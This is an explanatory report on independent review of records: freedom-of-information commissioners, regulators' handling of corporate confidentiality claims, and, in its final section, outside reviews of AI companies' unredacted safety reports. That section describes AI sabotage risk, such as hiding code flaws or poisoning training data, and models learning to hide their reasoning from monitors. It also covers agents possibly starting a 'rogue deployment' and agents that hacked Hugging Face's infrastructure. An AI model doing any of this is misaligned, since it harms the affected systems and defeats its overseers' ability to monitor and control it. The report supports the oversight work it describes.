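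The Scottish commissioner had the power to take an authority to court for ignoring a decision, but had never used it. Authorities routinely complied anyway, and 37% of the appeals that closed during an investigation in 2010 ended in a settlement. The commissioner and his head of enforcement still considered the power essential. They recalled that authorities had ignored a 1994 code on access to information, which had no legal force.

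The two advisory commissioners had other ways to apply pressure. The German commissioner could send a formal complaint to a minister, who had to consider it, and could name uncooperative ministries in a report to parliament every two years. The Swiss commissioner joined the hardest mediations in person. The drafters of the Swiss law did not give the commissioner binding power because they feared it would make officials defensive and spoil the mediation.

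The comparison of Scotland and Switzerland does not show that binding power makes little difference. A Scottish authority that settles knows the commissioner could otherwise order release, so the power may lead to some settlements even when it is not used. The appeals may also differ between the two countries. If Swiss requesters brought only their strongest cases, an equal share of disclosures would mean the Swiss commissioner had achieved less. The Swiss commissioner's staff told the interviewers that they would like binding power to use against offices that refuse to cooperate.

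Holsen and Pasquier acknowledge that four cases cannot represent all review bodies, that India is much poorer than the other three countries, and that they did not examine differences in bureaucratic tradition, which could matter more than legal powers. They conclude only that the effect of binding power depends on what "binding" means in each country and on whether the body uses it. The Indian evidence supports this well, but it is evidence against orders that nobody enforces and provides little information about orders backed by a court.

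### Compliance rates and their denominators

A compliance rate is the share of a review body's conclusions that record-holders carry out. The available figures measure such different things that they cannot be ranked.

| Review body | Period | Figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's board (advisory) | Year to March 2025 | 5 departures (0.4%) | 1,268 rulings made after a report, including reports that backed the agency |
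| Japan's board (advisory) | Year to March 2024 | No departures | 891 rulings of the same kind |
| India's central commission (binding) | Reported in 2009 | 20–30% carried out | Decisions that required full disclosure |
| New Zealand's ombudsmen (subject to a minister's veto) | July 1983 to April 1987 | 14 vetoes (15%) | 92 recommendations |
| Canada's commissioner (binding) | Year to March 2026 | 22 court challenges (6%) | 340 orders, most of them about late replies |

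The Canadian figure covers only open challenges, some of which may concern orders from the previous year. It leaves out orders that institutions neither obeyed nor challenged. For refusals to disclose alone, the figure would be 4 of 52, or about 8%.

Other bodies' figures would need similar care. French administrations tell CADA only what they intend to do about an opinion, so a rate based on their replies measures intentions. The rate also depends on whether CADA counts silence as a refusal or leaves it out. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions and reports how often they accept its proposals, but those proposals cover every kind of maladministration, not just access to documents. Swiss law does not require an authority to tell the commissioner what it finally decided.

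### Japan's near-perfect record

Japan's interior ministry surveys government agencies every year and counts the rulings that differ from the review board's report. It found five in the year to March 2025 and none the year before, out of 2,159 rulings over the two years.

Most of those rulings required no concession from the agency. In the year to March 2025, the reviewers upheld the agency in 871 of 1,154 reports, about three-quarters. A stricter test would count only the reports that favoured the requester. Agencies granted 314 appeals wholly or partly after receiving a report that year. If all five departures were refusals to release what the reviewers wanted released, agencies rejected about 5 of 319 favourable reports, or 1.6%, which is still very low for advice that an agency may legally decline.

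The European Commission had made a similar observation in January 2019, when it approved transfers of personal data to Japan. Its decision describes the board's report as not legally binding but "in almost all cases followed", according to a copy published by Proteus Cyber, which sells data-protection software. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 1/2023 on the first review of the functioning of the adequacy* (2023) gives the decision's official number as 2019/419. The Commission was describing cases where people challenge how an agency has handled their personal data, while the interior ministry counted requests for government records, so the count is consistent with the Commission's statement but does not directly confirm it.

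The five departures matter more than the overall rate suggests because four of them came from the finance ministry, which made only 13 rulings after a report that year, according to the interior ministry's breakdown. The foreign ministry made the other.

At least some of the finance ministry's departures came from a scandal over its own records. The ministry had falsified documents about the cut-price sale of state land to Moritomo Gakuen, a school operator, and Toshio Akagi, an official in its regional bureau, killed himself. In August 2021 his widow, Masako Akagi, asked for the documents that the ministry had voluntarily given to prosecutors. The ministry refused to say whether any existed, claiming that an answer could impede investigations. In March 2024 the review board concluded that the ministry and its regional bureau should withdraw their refusals. The ministry refused again in May,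 according to Jiji Press.

In August 2024 the board issued two more reports against the ministry and the bureau, about documents from the same investigation. If the ministry rejected those too, the two pairs of reports would account for all four of its departures.

Akagi had also sued. The Osaka District Court found the refusal lawful, but on 30 January 2025 the Osaka High Court set the refusal aside. The investigation had ended in August 2019, two years before her request, so an answer could no longer harm it. The judges also thought the documents would reveal little about the prosecutors' aims, because the ministry itself had chosen which ones to hand over. The government did not appeal, and the ministry began releasing documents that April.

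A compliance rate of 99.6% thus included a refusal in the kind of case where people most need an independent reviewer. Most disputes are routine, so a requester can learn little from the average about what an agency will do when the record could embarrass its leaders.

An agency can also delay complying with a report, and the delay does not count as a departure from it. In 2005 Japanese ministries agreed to rule on an appeal within 30 days of a report that upheld their decision, and normally within 60 days of any other report. The interior ministry found that at the end of March 2025, 266 appeals had a report but no ruling, and 115 of these had waited more than 60 days since the report. The patent office had 59 of these overdue cases and the foreign ministry had 44.

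Delays before the board receives a case are more common. Of the 1,980 appeals that agencies referred that year, 53% had waited more than 90 days, up from 44% the year before. Agencies were still holding another 2,884 appeals that were more than 90 days old, 2,500 of them at the defence ministry. Some of these may be legally invalid and need no referral.

### One review body, four compliance rates

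Suppose two review bodies each receive 100 appeals against redactions like those in the bridge report. The first is cautious and rules against the ministry in only 10 cases, where the redactions were obvious mistakes. The ministry releases all 10 records, so the compliance rate is 100%. The second rules against the ministry in 50 cases. The ministry releases 35 of those records, so the rate is 70%. The second body has a lower compliance rate, but the public gets more than three times as many records.

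Suppose that in 20 of those 35 cases the ministry released the record as soon as the reviewers demanded it, and the requester withdrew the appeal. The second body then issues only 30 opinions against the ministry, which follows 15 of them. In 5 of those 15, the ministry removes one of the redactions that the reviewers rejected but keeps another. The public has the same records as before, but the body could now report any of four compliance rates.

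| Method of counting | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every unjustified refusal, with early releases as successes | 35 of 50 | 70% |
| Only opinions against the ministry | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| The same, with partial release as a failure | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Every opinion, including those that upheld the ministry | 65 of 80 | 81% |

The Japanese count uses the last method and leaves out cases that ended early. In the year to March 2025, 28 cases were withdrawn, and the survey does not include the reasons. Agencies granted another six appeals in full without a report. Some of these may be successes for the system, because the prospect of review can make an agency reconsider.

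Reviewers who depend on a ministry's cooperation may become cautious and stop recommending releases that they expect officials to reject. Compliance would then rise even as the reviewers became less useful. A review body could make this easier to detect by publishing the outcome of every appeal, including withdrawn ones, along with how many passages its reviewers wanted released and how many the ministry released.

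### Why would an agency follow advice?

Legal force cannot explain why Japanese agencies follow advice while Indian officials ignored orders. Japanese agencies may comply because the review board publishes its reasons, so an agency that refuses must openly contradict reviewers who have usually seen the record. But the board's published reasons did not stop the finance ministry from refusing in the Akagi case. Published reasons may matter even less in Switzerland, where an official told Holsen and Pasquier that newspapers report court decisions but never the commissioner's recommendations.

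Publicity can also damage cooperation. When Canada's commissioner had only advisory powers, the office graded institutions in published report cards and issued 36 subpoenas to officials between 1999 and 2002. According to research that Holsen and Pasquier cite, these tactics increased hostility and led the administration to lose trust in the office.

The Japanese figures fit better with the idea that ministries comply because they deal with the reviewers repeatedly. In the year to March 2025, the defence ministry made 575 rulings after a report and the health ministry made 199, and the interior ministry's breakdown shows that neither departed from a report. Both face the reviewers constantly, and if they became known for ignoring reports, they could lose the benefit of the doubt in later cases. The finance ministry, with 13 rulings, had less to lose. But one scandal may explain most of the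 difference between the ministries. The defence ministry also had by far the most overdue appeals, so an agency that depends on good relations with its reviewers may find it easier to delay a case than to defy them.

The prospect of a lawsuit gives an advisory opinion some force. In Germany, a requester can cite the commissioner's opinion in court as a legal argument from a respected institution, so a ministry that expects to lose has a reason to comply. This pressure does not always work. In Akagi's case, the ministry rejected the board's report while her lawsuit was under way, though it had won in the lower court and may have expected to win again.

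The expectation of consequences seems the most convincing explanation for compliance, although it requires someone to find out whether the record-holder obeyed. Canada's commissioner credits her lawsuits for the fall in ignored orders. She has an interest in doing so, but the Indian evidence also supports this explanation, because officials there had little reason to expect any consequences.

There is less evidence that parliamentary attention makes record-holders comply. One German interviewee thought that a critical mention in the commissioner's report to parliament could have political consequences, but the study did not measure them. New Zealand's vetoes stopped once the cabinet had to defend them before Parliament, but this requirement was only one of several changes.

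Some record-holders fail to comply because they lack staff or cannot find the records, rather than out of defiance. In their earlier study, Holsen and Pasquier found a lack of resources and a bureaucratic culture of secrecy in all four of the countries they later compared. In India, record-keeping was also too poor for officials to locate information. An official who cannot find the bridge report cannot release it, whether the reviewers have ordered its release or only recommended it. Japanese agencies blame their late rulings on large volumes of documents and heavy workloads. These explanations are convenient for the agencies, but in many of these cases more staff would probably improve compliance more than a threat of punishment would.

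Canada's commissioner, whose office regularly assesses federal institutions, found that strong leadership was the most important factor in a successful access office. Managers decide how many staff answer requests and whether those staff can expect support when they recommend releasing embarrassing records.

Strict rules on disclosure may also change the excuses that agencies give. In Mexico, where the transparency institute's decisions were final for public bodies, officials rejected a growing number of requests after 2008 by claiming that the information did not exist. Holsen and Pasquier do not establish why, but reviewers find such a claim harder to disprove than a bad argument about national security.

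### Who protects the reviewers?

Mexico's institute, known as INAI, was unable to decide cases for several months well before its abolition. The constitution had made it autonomous in 2014, but it still depended on politicians to fill its seats. In March 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador rejected two commissioners whom the Senate had chosen. From April the institute had four of its seven commissioners, one fewer than it needed to decide cases. Thousands of appeals piled up until August, when the Supreme Court allowed the four to proceed. Agencies had no new decisions to disobey during those months, so the shutdown would not have lowered the institute's compliance rate.

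A constitutional amendment published on 20 December 2024 then abolished INAI, and a new transparency law took effect on 21 March 2025. The government argued that the change would save money and end duplication. The law gave INAI's work on federal agencies to the ministry for anti-corruption and good governance, which handles appeals through a subordinate body called Transparency for the People. Requesters can still appeal, but one part of the executive now reviews refusals by the others, and an official who orders an embarrassing release works for a minister whom the president appoints.

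The United States disabled an oversight board without changing its statute. Members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes and publish advice that agencies may decline, though the board does not review refusals to disclose records. The law provides for five members serving six-year terms, with no more than three from one party. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members, which left one member, two short of a quorum.

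Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The statute does not expressly say when a president may remove a member, so the court had to decide what Congress had implied. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the removals unlawful. He reasoned that the board could not do its job of overseeing the executive branch if the president could dismiss its members at will. The government appealed, and in July the appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the case.

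The dismissals also affected a second reviewer, the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. The executive order that provided for the court had invited the board to check every year how the complaints system was working, but the board could not do this without a quorum.

An express rule against dismissal without cause would have given LeBlanc and Felten a stronger statutory argument. It might not have settled the matter, because the Trump administration has also argued that the constitution lets presidents remove the heads of independent agencies despite such rules. A rule on dismissal also does not protect a member whose term is ending, which matters most where terms are short, as on Japan's review board.

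A government can weaken a reviewer more slowly by holding down its budget. If appeals double and the budget stays the same, requesters wait longer and staff have less time to question each redaction. The compliance rate need not change, because ministries can still follow every opinion the body issues. A legislature can reduce the risk by setting the budget itself instead of passing it through a ministry that the body reviews.

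Other rules can keep a body working when politicians neglect or oppose it. If members stay in office until their successors arrive, a government can't create a vacancy by doing nothing. A quorum based on filled seats, instead of the number in the statute, would have let INAI's four commissioners continue working in April 2023. No such rule could have saved the institute in 2024, because the majority that wanted to abolish it had enough votes to amend the constitution.

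## Who reviews companies' claims that their records are confidential?

Suppose only the contractor has the repair log for the worn bridge. The reporter would usually have no right to see it, because access laws mostly cover public bodies. If the ministry had a copy, she could request it, but the contractor could object that it contained trade secrets.

In most legal systems, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A contractor's formula for quick-setting concrete could qualify, but the fact that the concrete cracked within a week probably would not, since no competitor could use it to make better concrete. Companies have a motive to claim protection for both kinds of information, because news of the cracking might lose the contractor its next job, and an official who doesn't know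 the industry may struggle to tell the two apart.

Regulators also have reasons to accept companies' confidentiality claims. A company may sue a regulator that releases its secret, and may be less forthcoming next time. Losing cooperation is less of a risk when the company needs something from the regulator. A pesticide maker that wants a product approved has to satisfy the regulator, but a regulator investigating a company already in business relies partly on what the company is willing to explain.

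Four regulatory systems routinely deal with these problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects information about chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) receives studies from companies that want approval for products such as pesticides and food additives. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services, pay for a yearly audit and publish the reports. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In all four, the regulator already has the full text, so the dispute is over what the public may read.

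| System | Who claims confidentiality? | Who checks? | What does the public get? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, US | The company that submits the information | EPA, for some claims in full and others by sample | EPA's rulings, and information it refuses to protect | The company, to a federal district court |
| Food safety, EU | The applicant for approval | EFSA, for every claim | The applicant's edited version, then anything EFSA refuses to protect | The applicant, to EFSA and then the EU courts |
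| Online platforms, EU | The platform, by redacting its reports | The European Commission and a national regulator, with no duty to rule on each redaction | The redacted reports | The platform, to the EU courts, if the Commission penalises it |
| Auditors, US | Nobody, because the law makes criticisms of quality controls private at first | The PCAOB, which decides whether the firm has fixed the problem | Only the criticisms that the firm did not fix | The audit firm, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

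The last column lists only companies. Someone who thinks a regulator has kept too much of a record confidential usually has to request it under an access law and then challenge the refusal.

### Proof when the company makes the claim

A company that has to defend its confidentiality claims only when somebody challenges them can mark every page confidential without first justifying any of it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company normally has to justify a claim when it submits the information. The Act exempts some categories from this requirement, such as details of manufacturing processes and the names of customers, and EPA leaves these out of its routine reviews. Companies generally cannot keep health and safety studies of chemicals on the market confidential, except for passages that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

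Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish all the information that supports an application, except for data whose confidentiality the applicant has justified to EFSA. EU food law limits the kinds of information that can be kept confidential, and the applicant must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests.

Platforms make their own redactions before they publish a report. They may remove confidential information and passages that could make the service insecure, undermine public security or harm users. According to the European Commission's *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act*, a platform must send the Commission and the national regulator a statement that justifies each redaction separately. It cannot claim that a whole report is confidential. It should also black out the text visibly, so that readers know something was removed and can question it.

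The Commission applies a three-part test from EU case law to claims of confidentiality. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at risk must be objectively worthy of protection when weighed against the public's interest in publication. Information about the cracked concrete could meet the first two conditions if only the contractor and the ministry knew about it and publication would ruin the contractor. It should fail the third, because a contractor's wish to hide a defect from people who cross the bridge does not deserve protection. Without the third condition, companies could most easily hide their worst failures, because disclosing those would harm them most.

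Regulators do not always have to give reasons for their decisions. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a US campaign group, examined the first 667 rulings that EPA published, in December 2019. EPA had approved 609 of the claims in full, and for 608 of them it gave the same one-sentence explanation, that the submission met the legal requirements and the company had supported its claims. Except where a claim concerned a chemical's identity, readers could not tell what kind of information EPA had agreed to protect. A company that loses gets written reasons, which it needs for an appeal, but the public cannot judge from the one-sentence explanation whether EPA was right to approve a claim.

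### Checking every claim or a sample

EPA does not have to check everything. According to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, the agency has 90 days to rule on every claim that hides the identity of a chemical already offered for sale, and on a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims open to review. ("CBI" stands for confidential business information.)

By 1 April 2025, EPA had made final rulings in 10,693 cases received since June 2016, when Congress tightened the Act. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 cases (61%), denied every claim in 3,042 (28%), and split its decision in 1,168 (11%). Companies had claimed too much, or failed to prove their claims, in about two out of five cases. They withdrew their claims in another 573 cases.

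These results are much less favourable to companies than the first 667 rulings, in which EPA approved 91% of claims in full. EPA may have become stricter, or the mix of claims may have changed. EPA also changed how it counts cases in August 2021. It now treats most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, so one poorly supported submission can produce many denials.

The size of EPA's backlog is unclear because its figures conflict. EPA gives the total number of cases subject to review as 25,027, but its categories add up to almost 35,000, including 17,364 listed as still under review. If the stated total is right and includes the cases that EPA closed without a ruling, about 7,500 were still under review. EPA also extended its deadline for reviewing older claims about chemical identities by two years, to February 2026. In 2024, it sent out final rulings for only 254 of 520 chemicals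 because of faults in its computer systems.

Sampling saves staff time, but it does little to discourage excessive claims unless a failed claim has consequences for the company. Suppose a company wants to hide a fact that does not qualify as confidential, and EPA reviews one claim in four. The company has a 75% chance of keeping the fact secret. If EPA picks the claim and denies it, the company is roughly where it would have been without the claim, apart from the time and money spent on paperwork. The company has to certify that its supporting statements are true, but an honest claim can still be too broad. Reviewers could discourage excessive claims by checking all of a company's other claims after one fails, or by charging for failed claims.

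The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews every confidentiality claim. According to the website of FEFANA, a trade association for makers of specialty feed ingredients, the applicant submits a full version of its application and a redacted one. EFSA publishes the redacted version as soon as it accepts the application as valid, so a late decision on the claims delays only the publication of the redacted passages. EFSA has ten weeks after accepting the application to assess the claims, and it publishes any passages it finds the applicant had no good reason to withhold.

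EFSA sends the applicant a draft decision before making a final one. According to EFSA's *Confidentiality and sanitisation*, the applicant has two weeks to comment or withdraw the application, and another two weeks after the final decision to ask EFSA to reconsider. A company can therefore protect a secret by giving up its bid for approval. Few companies are likely to do so lightly, so EFSA can be firmer than a regulator that depends on voluntary cooperation.

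An agency can also limit how much information the public loses when a secret is justified. When EPA lets a company hide a chemical's identity, it assigns the chemical a unique identifier and lists it under a generic name. Readers can then see that several documents concern the same chemical without learning which chemical it is.

### Redactions that the regulator did not contest

Under the DSA, regulators receive the full report and the platform's reasons for each redaction, so they can check a redaction more easily than EPA can check a claim it has not sampled. Nineteen providers published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Each provider hires its own auditor. Some of the published reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.

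One journalist's request shows what can happen after a platform redacts its risk report. On 26 September 2023, he asked the European Commission for the first report by X, formerly Twitter, which the Commission had received twelve days earlier. The Commission refused. It began investigating X that December, and later argued that it could presume that releasing the report would harm both the investigation and X's commercial interests, so it did not assess the report passage by passage.

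The journalist complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the report. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day the law allowed, and the journalist objected that key parts were missing. In her *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025), the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to examine the report itself, including the passages X had blacked out, and to release as much as it could.

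The Commission declined. It said that if X did not answer a consultation, officials would have to decide for themselves whether highly sensitive information could be released, which could lead to lawsuits and damage the Commission's dialogue with the platform. It also argued that the journalist's interest in scrutinising X was private. The European Ombudsman rejected these arguments in her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), and pointed out that platforms are legally required to cooperate and face fines if they do not. She closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. Such findings are not binding, as MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes, so after more than two and a half years the journalist still had only X's version.

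The Commission's argument about sensitive information is hard to reconcile with its own guidance. The Commission warns platforms that it may treat unjustified redactions as an infringement, and to do that it must decide whether the redacted information is sensitive. Its concern for the investigation is more reasonable, since outside pressure could disrupt it. But the DSA requires platforms to publish their reports whether or not an investigation is under way.

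During the inquiry, the Commission told the ombudsman that it generally assesses platforms' redactions and the reasons for them. It later said that it had not contested the information X withheld. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was because every redaction was justified or because the Commission had more urgent disputes with X, since the platform gives its reasons only to regulators and the Commission does not have to publish a ruling on them. EPA's standard sentences at least show that someone has decided the claim.

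### Claims that expire

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, most confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company makes and justifies them again, according to an EPA document on omb.report. The first claims made under the 2016 rules reached the ten-year limit in June 2026, and EPA published a notice in January to warn companies.

Expiry suits trade secrets because their value tends to fade. A production method that gave a company an advantage in 2016 may be obsolete or widely known by 2026, and the company may not think it worth defending. The information can then become public without the agency reopening the file. Expiry also limits the harm from reviewing only a sample of claims, since information covered by a weak claim that escaped review will not stay secret indefinitely by default.

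But ten years is a long time for someone who works with the chemical. A fixed period also cannot fit every kind of information, because a sales forecast may be harmless to disclose after a year while a formula may stay valuable for decades. The DSA sets no expiry date for redactions. Platforms publish new reports every year, but the Act doesn't require them to restore the passages they removed from old ones.

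### Publication as the penalty for an unfixed problem

When the PCAOB inspects an audit firm, it writes a report in two main parts. The first covers failings in particular audits and is public. The second criticizes weaknesses in the firm's quality controls, such as poor supervision or training, and is initially private. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a criticism stays private if the firm addresses it to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

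The firm submits evidence of what it has done, and the inspection staff recommend a decision to the board. If the board finds the work unsatisfactory, the firm has 30 days to ask the SEC to review that finding. Unless the SEC overturns it, the PCAOB publishes the criticism. The PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023) lists the five things staff look for: whether the firm changed anything, and whether the change addressed the criticism, was well designed, was put into practice in time, and has worked or probably will.

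This arrangement gives the firm a reason to cooperate that it would lose if everything became public immediately. The firm can admit a weakness and pay to fix it without its clients finding out, but if it does nothing, they may read the criticism. The PCAOB added previously private criticisms to two published reports on 12 January 2026, to one on 26 March and to two more on 1 September. It also keeps a public list of firms that failed to fix their problems.

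*Analysis of Satisfactory and Unsatisfactory Remediation Determinations*, a PCAOB staff discussion paper based on 34 firms, found that firms usually passed review of their repairs when they traced a problem to its cause and combined several measures, such as compulsory new templates, training and checks on whether staff followed them. They tended to fail when they merely asserted that they already complied, or repeated training that had not worked before. In one failed repair, only two of the seven partners who needed the training attended it.

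A firm can pass without eliminating the problem. The board may accept serious progress on a longer project, and a strong effort to fix a deficiency can outweigh later inspections that find it again. This is sensible if the aim is to encourage effort, since large firms cannot change their habits in a year. But someone who finds no published criticism of a firm cannot tell whether inspectors had none, whether the firm satisfied the board, or whether the board has yet to decide.

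The law gives the firm 12 months to fix problems but sets no comparable deadline for the board's decision. According to PCAOB staff slides from 2026, the board has taken between four months and three years after the firm's time ran out. In the slides' example, the inspection report on audits of 2024 accounts is dated March 2026, so the firm would have until March 2027 to fix any problems. If the board took as long as it has in the past, investors would read about an unfixed problem between July 2027 and March 2030. The staff propose a target of four to nine months.

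Conditional publication also requires outsiders to trust the body that decides whether the condition has been met, because the law keeps its deliberations confidential. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) explains why that trust is under strain. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found that the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 26% of the audits it examined. That share fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's share fell from 37% to 5% in two years. Over roughly the same period, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

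These figures come from the public part of the reports, and the firms may have improved. The post calculates that chance alone is very unlikely to explain the fall from 2024 to 2025, but this calculation can't distinguish better audits from softer inspections. The post suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings the staff had proposed, though it calls this speculation. Part of its evidence is that the board approved the four reports on dates up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before it had dated all four the same day. The drafts would settle the question. They are confidential, but the firms may show them to their clients' audit committees, and Congress could ask for them.

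The PCAOB is redesigning its reports, and the staff slides suggest leaving out some minor findings that it publishes now. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, denies any intention to make reporting less transparent, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*.

### A review board that a company created

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It does not rule on confidentiality, but it shows how much outside review a company may accept when no law requires it.

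The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta under the company's own rules, unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations about wider policies are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly, normally within 60 days. Meta therefore lets outsiders make the final decision on single posts, where losing does it little harm, and keeps control of the rules that govern billions of others. Meta funds the board through a trust it cannot revoke, which protects the members from sudden retaliation, though the trust will eventually need more money from Meta.

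Meta's Oversight Board has no legal power to demand records. Meta has promised to give the board the information it reasonably needs, but Meta largely decides what that is. When the board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked 46 questions, and Meta declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. Meta also told the board that cross-check, which gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal, applied to only a small number of decisions. That September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported from documents leaked by an employee that the system covered millions of users, which the board's questions had not revealed. The board concluded that Meta had not been fully forthcoming, and Meta conceded that its description had been misleading.

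By 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta had carried out or reported progress on most of them, but "progress" includes unfinished work. The board distinguishes between recommendations that it can confirm through published information were carried out and those for which it has only Meta's word that the work is done or that Meta was already doing it. Only the first group is good evidence of compliance, because the board cannot inspect Meta's systems to check the rest.

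## Who outside AI companies has reviewed their unredacted safety records?

Some AI developers have shared unredacted safety records, the documents in which they assess the risks of their own models, giving outsiders more access than Meta's Oversight Board has. They have most often shared them with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do and whether they might escape human control. These reviews are voluntary, unlike audits required by statute, and their terms have changed several times in little more than a year.

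METR's most detailed comments on redactions concern Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the "sabotage risk" from its model Claude Opus 4.6. This is the risk that the model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or poisoning the data for training future models. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR assessed both the argument for that conclusion and Anthropic's decisions about which parts of it to redact.

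### Five redactions and four tests

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, the reviewers applied four tests:

1. Scope: what kind of information had Anthropic removed, and how much?
2. Justification: did METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly?
3. Balance: did the redactions fairly weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency?
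4. Materiality: did any hidden passage matter to one of METR's disagreements with the report?

The second and third tests resemble an information commissioner's work on exemptions and the public interest. The materiality test instead lets readers know whether a passage they cannot see would change the argument.

Anthropic had redacted five passages and marked each with a footnote, labelling four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought two of the labels were imprecise, because one passage labelled "intellectual property" was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could release some of the information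 in one passage with little downside, but it did not say which passage, so readers could not press Anthropic to release it.

The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found parts of Anthropic's reasoning weak. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. The original answers were in a document Anthropic had already published, so METR needed no special access to make this criticism.

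### Information that never reached the report

METR also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received private answers. It did not review whether each answer should have been in Anthropic's report, though some changed METR's assessment. For example, METR asked why the new model refused fewer tasks related to AI safety research than earlier models had. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped its criticism, but the public still does not know why the refusals fell.

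The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how much a developer is keeping secret, because readers can see a redaction but not information that was left out altogether. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that AI could automate research. METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

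METR first used the four tests in a 2025 pilot. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the Claude Opus 4 models and describes itself as practice for obligations that Anthropic's own safety policy might later impose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified and described them as relatively small, covering details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data.

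Some of the hidden details were important because they helped to show that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The published version then included the fact that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing used to train the model, but not the estimate itself. These details supported METR's agreement with Anthropic. METR reported them even though its materiality test, read strictly, covers only disagreements.

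The pilot also included a way to look for problems that the report did not mention. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To test the answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

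In one case, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise its report. Anthropic had stated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its reasoning from the people and programs monitoring it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This is the best example of an outside reviewer correcting a safety record, although it depended on Anthropic's willingness to investigate and report what it found.

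### A joint assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to stop.

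The companies had less control over the text than Anthropic had in March, but they could withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the release of their information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company started and then withdrew. Redactions were also marked less completely. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that companies had removed other interesting details without a note.

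METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stood by its conclusions, but a reviewer that needs the companies' permission for its next review has a reason to be cautious.

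### The Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI. Agents powered by its models had set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reported that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

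Under their original plan, the investigators would have written their report from an incomplete record. They found the gaps because they had enough of the data to see that some was missing. OpenAI provided the fuller records, and the investigators praised the access they eventually received.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgments in drafting, editing and redacting. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry, because companies could not turn them away.

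### Who controls what evaluators publish?

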